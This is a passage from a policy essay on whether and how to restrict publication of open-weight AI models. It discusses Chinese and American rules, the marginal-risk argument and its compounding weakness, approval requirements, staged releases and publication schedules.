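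An American approval requirement would apply only to part of the market. Blocking Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, would have left a stronger Chinese one, K3.1 Pro, online. This is a good argument against strict rules for American models that trail the best Chinese ones, but it doesn't apply to rules for a model that would surpass them.

### China can stop releases but has mostly allowed them

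China's government has more power over its developers than the American government has over its own. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights by legal or other means. Since Beijing allowed the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he concludes that officials did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk.

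Openness benefits China by putting its technology into businesses around the world and putting pressure on American companies' prices. It also suits developers that have too few chips to serve many customers themselves. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for security and control. Webster takes this as a sign that the government has not settled how to balance openness and control. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely cause.

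The government's concern about control has since become more explicit. In September, the national standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Its preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that models have begun to show signs of improving themselves. The framework classifies risks, suggests technical and administrative responses, and has appendices on grading risks and managing AI agents. It is guidance, not a licensing law, but Chinese companies have good reason to follow it because the regulator supports it. The Bulgarian article attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to the change in official attitudes, though such a direct link is hard to confirm.

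China's draft export controls of 16 October could have more legal force. They cover 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports.

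The exemption follows the same logic as the American one, since a licence cannot recall a file that is already public. The simplified licence may matter more. If a first upload counts as an export, the government could refuse it before publication, which it generally cannot do under the American rules. How strict this would be depends on the final list and on how officials treat applications. Routine approval would change little, but if officials seriously examined models' hacking ability, China's government would in effect decide whether the world's strongest open-weight models could be published.

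### The marginal-risk argument

Most of these rules depend on a judgement about how much harm a release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known version of this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed to compare the danger from an open model with the danger that already exists from closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines. The argument for release runs roughly as follows:

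1. A release should count as harmful only to the extent that it causes harm that would not have happened otherwise.
2. People who want to cause harm can already use existing open-weight models, hosted models, software and published knowledge.
3. If a new model adds little to what those people can do, publishing it causes little extra harm.
4. Open weights bring real benefits, so a developer should be free to publish when the extra benefit exceeds the extra harm.

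The first premise is sound but limited. A model that can write a fraudulent email is not a new danger if criminals already write such emails by the million. If a government did not have to compare a tool's risks with existing ones, it could ban almost any useful tool by listing its possible abuses. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made the same comparison in July 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it did not rule out later restrictions.

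Whether the second premise holds depends on the attacker's expertise. An expert may be able to assemble an attack from scattered papers and tools, while a novice needs someone to explain each step. Criminals also have limited access to a hosted model, because its owner can refuse them and close their accounts. Comparing a new open-weight model with the best hosted one therefore makes the release look safer than it is. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both closed and open models, and the comparison with open models is the better guide to what a release adds.

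The third premise is the hardest to establish. Tests have margins of error, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in practical use. If a model matches its predecessor's score at a tenth of the running cost, an attacker can make ten times as many attempts for the same money. The premise is best supported when a model is clearly weaker than an existing one in every dangerous skill and no cheaper or easier to run.

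The fourth premise applies the same test to benefits, a step that supporters of open release sometimes forget. If a new model is barely more capable than those already available, it probably also adds little for researchers and hospitals. It may still be worth publishing because it has a better licence, discloses its training data or comes from a country the user trusts. These benefits do not require greater capability, so a developer could often deliver them by publishing a model that adds no new danger.

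### When small steps add up

Even if every step of the argument holds for each release, a long series of releases can produce a result that nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the expected harm from open-weight models by no more than 10%. After seven such releases, the total is:

1.1^7 ≈ 1.95

The expected harm has nearly doubled, even though each developer followed the rule. If a new leader appeared every 50 days, this increase would take less than a year.

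The regulator could instead compare every model with the situation on a fixed date, such as 1 January. The first release, at 10% above that level, would pass, and the second, at 21%, would fail. A fixed baseline stops the drift, but if a foreign company has already published a model at the 21% level, refusing a similar domestic model would deprive users of some benefit and prevent very little harm.

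A related objection is that each release lowers the standard for the next. Once the least careful developer publishes a model, others can point to it and argue that theirs add no new risk. Transformer describes this reasoning as one of the wider harms of DeepSeek's earlier lack of testing, since another dangerous model seems to make no difference if such models will exist anyway. DeepSeek's levels reward the same behaviour, because a competitor's reckless release can move DeepSeek's own model from L3 to L1.

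When a developer judges how much risk its release would add, it should compare its model only with those that people can already download. Once K3.1 Pro is on thousands of computers, a slightly weaker model from another company hardly changes what criminals can do, and withholding it would not reduce the risk that already exists. The developer should not count models that it only expects competitors to publish. Otherwise, two companies with equally dangerous unreleased models could each argue that the other will publish soon, and both would then release something that neither should have.

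Marginal risk is a good test of what a single developer's release would change, but a poor way to decide how much total risk a society should accept. That decision needs a fixed limit, which one company cannot enforce on its rivals. A government can enforce a limit within its own borders, but the strongest open-weight models come from one country and people download them everywhere. A limit on total risk would therefore need at least China and the United States to accept similar limits.

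### Approval, stages and schedules

Requiring a regulator's approval before release is the most direct way to enforce a limit. The regulator does not profit from publication and can refuse while the weights are still private. Officials would need skilled testers and a deadline, or staff shortages could delay harmless models for months. They would also tend to be too cautious, since the public blames a regulator for a disaster but rarely notices when it delays a useful model. Requiring approval only for models that would surpass all existing open-weight models in a dangerous skill would keep most of the benefit with far less work.

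In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few trusted testers, then offers a hosted version, and publishes the weights last. This turns one irreversible decision into several smaller ones. Each stage is useful only if the developer leaves enough time to learn from it and is willing to stop. Moonshot announced the release date of Kimi K3's weights in advance, so if it had found a serious problem the day before, it would have had to miss that date or publish anyway. The hosted stage may also miss dangers that appear only after users retrain the model.

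Delaying publication can help defenders even if the tests find nothing. A developer might wait until closed models have had the same hacking ability for six months, so that software companies can use those models to find and repair faults first. The benefit is much smaller for biology, because six months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Delay can also hurt defenders who rely on open models, because they would face attackers with newer closed ones.

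The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed an incentive instead of a prohibition. AI companies would receive an antitrust safe harbour (protection from certain competition lawsuits) in exchange for releasing open models on a schedule. Companies worried about safety could cooperate with less legal risk, and the public would be sure of getting models that might otherwise stay closed. Defenders would also know how long they had to prepare for each release.

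The weakness of a publication schedule is that a company would promise to publish a model before anyone knew what it could do. Some leading companies might also use the agreement's protection to limit competition and publish only models that had lost their commercial value. To partly address these problems, the agreement could protect only cooperation on safety, require an outside body to test each model before release, and postpone the release if the model failed. Publication would then be the normal outcome, but someone could still refuse it.
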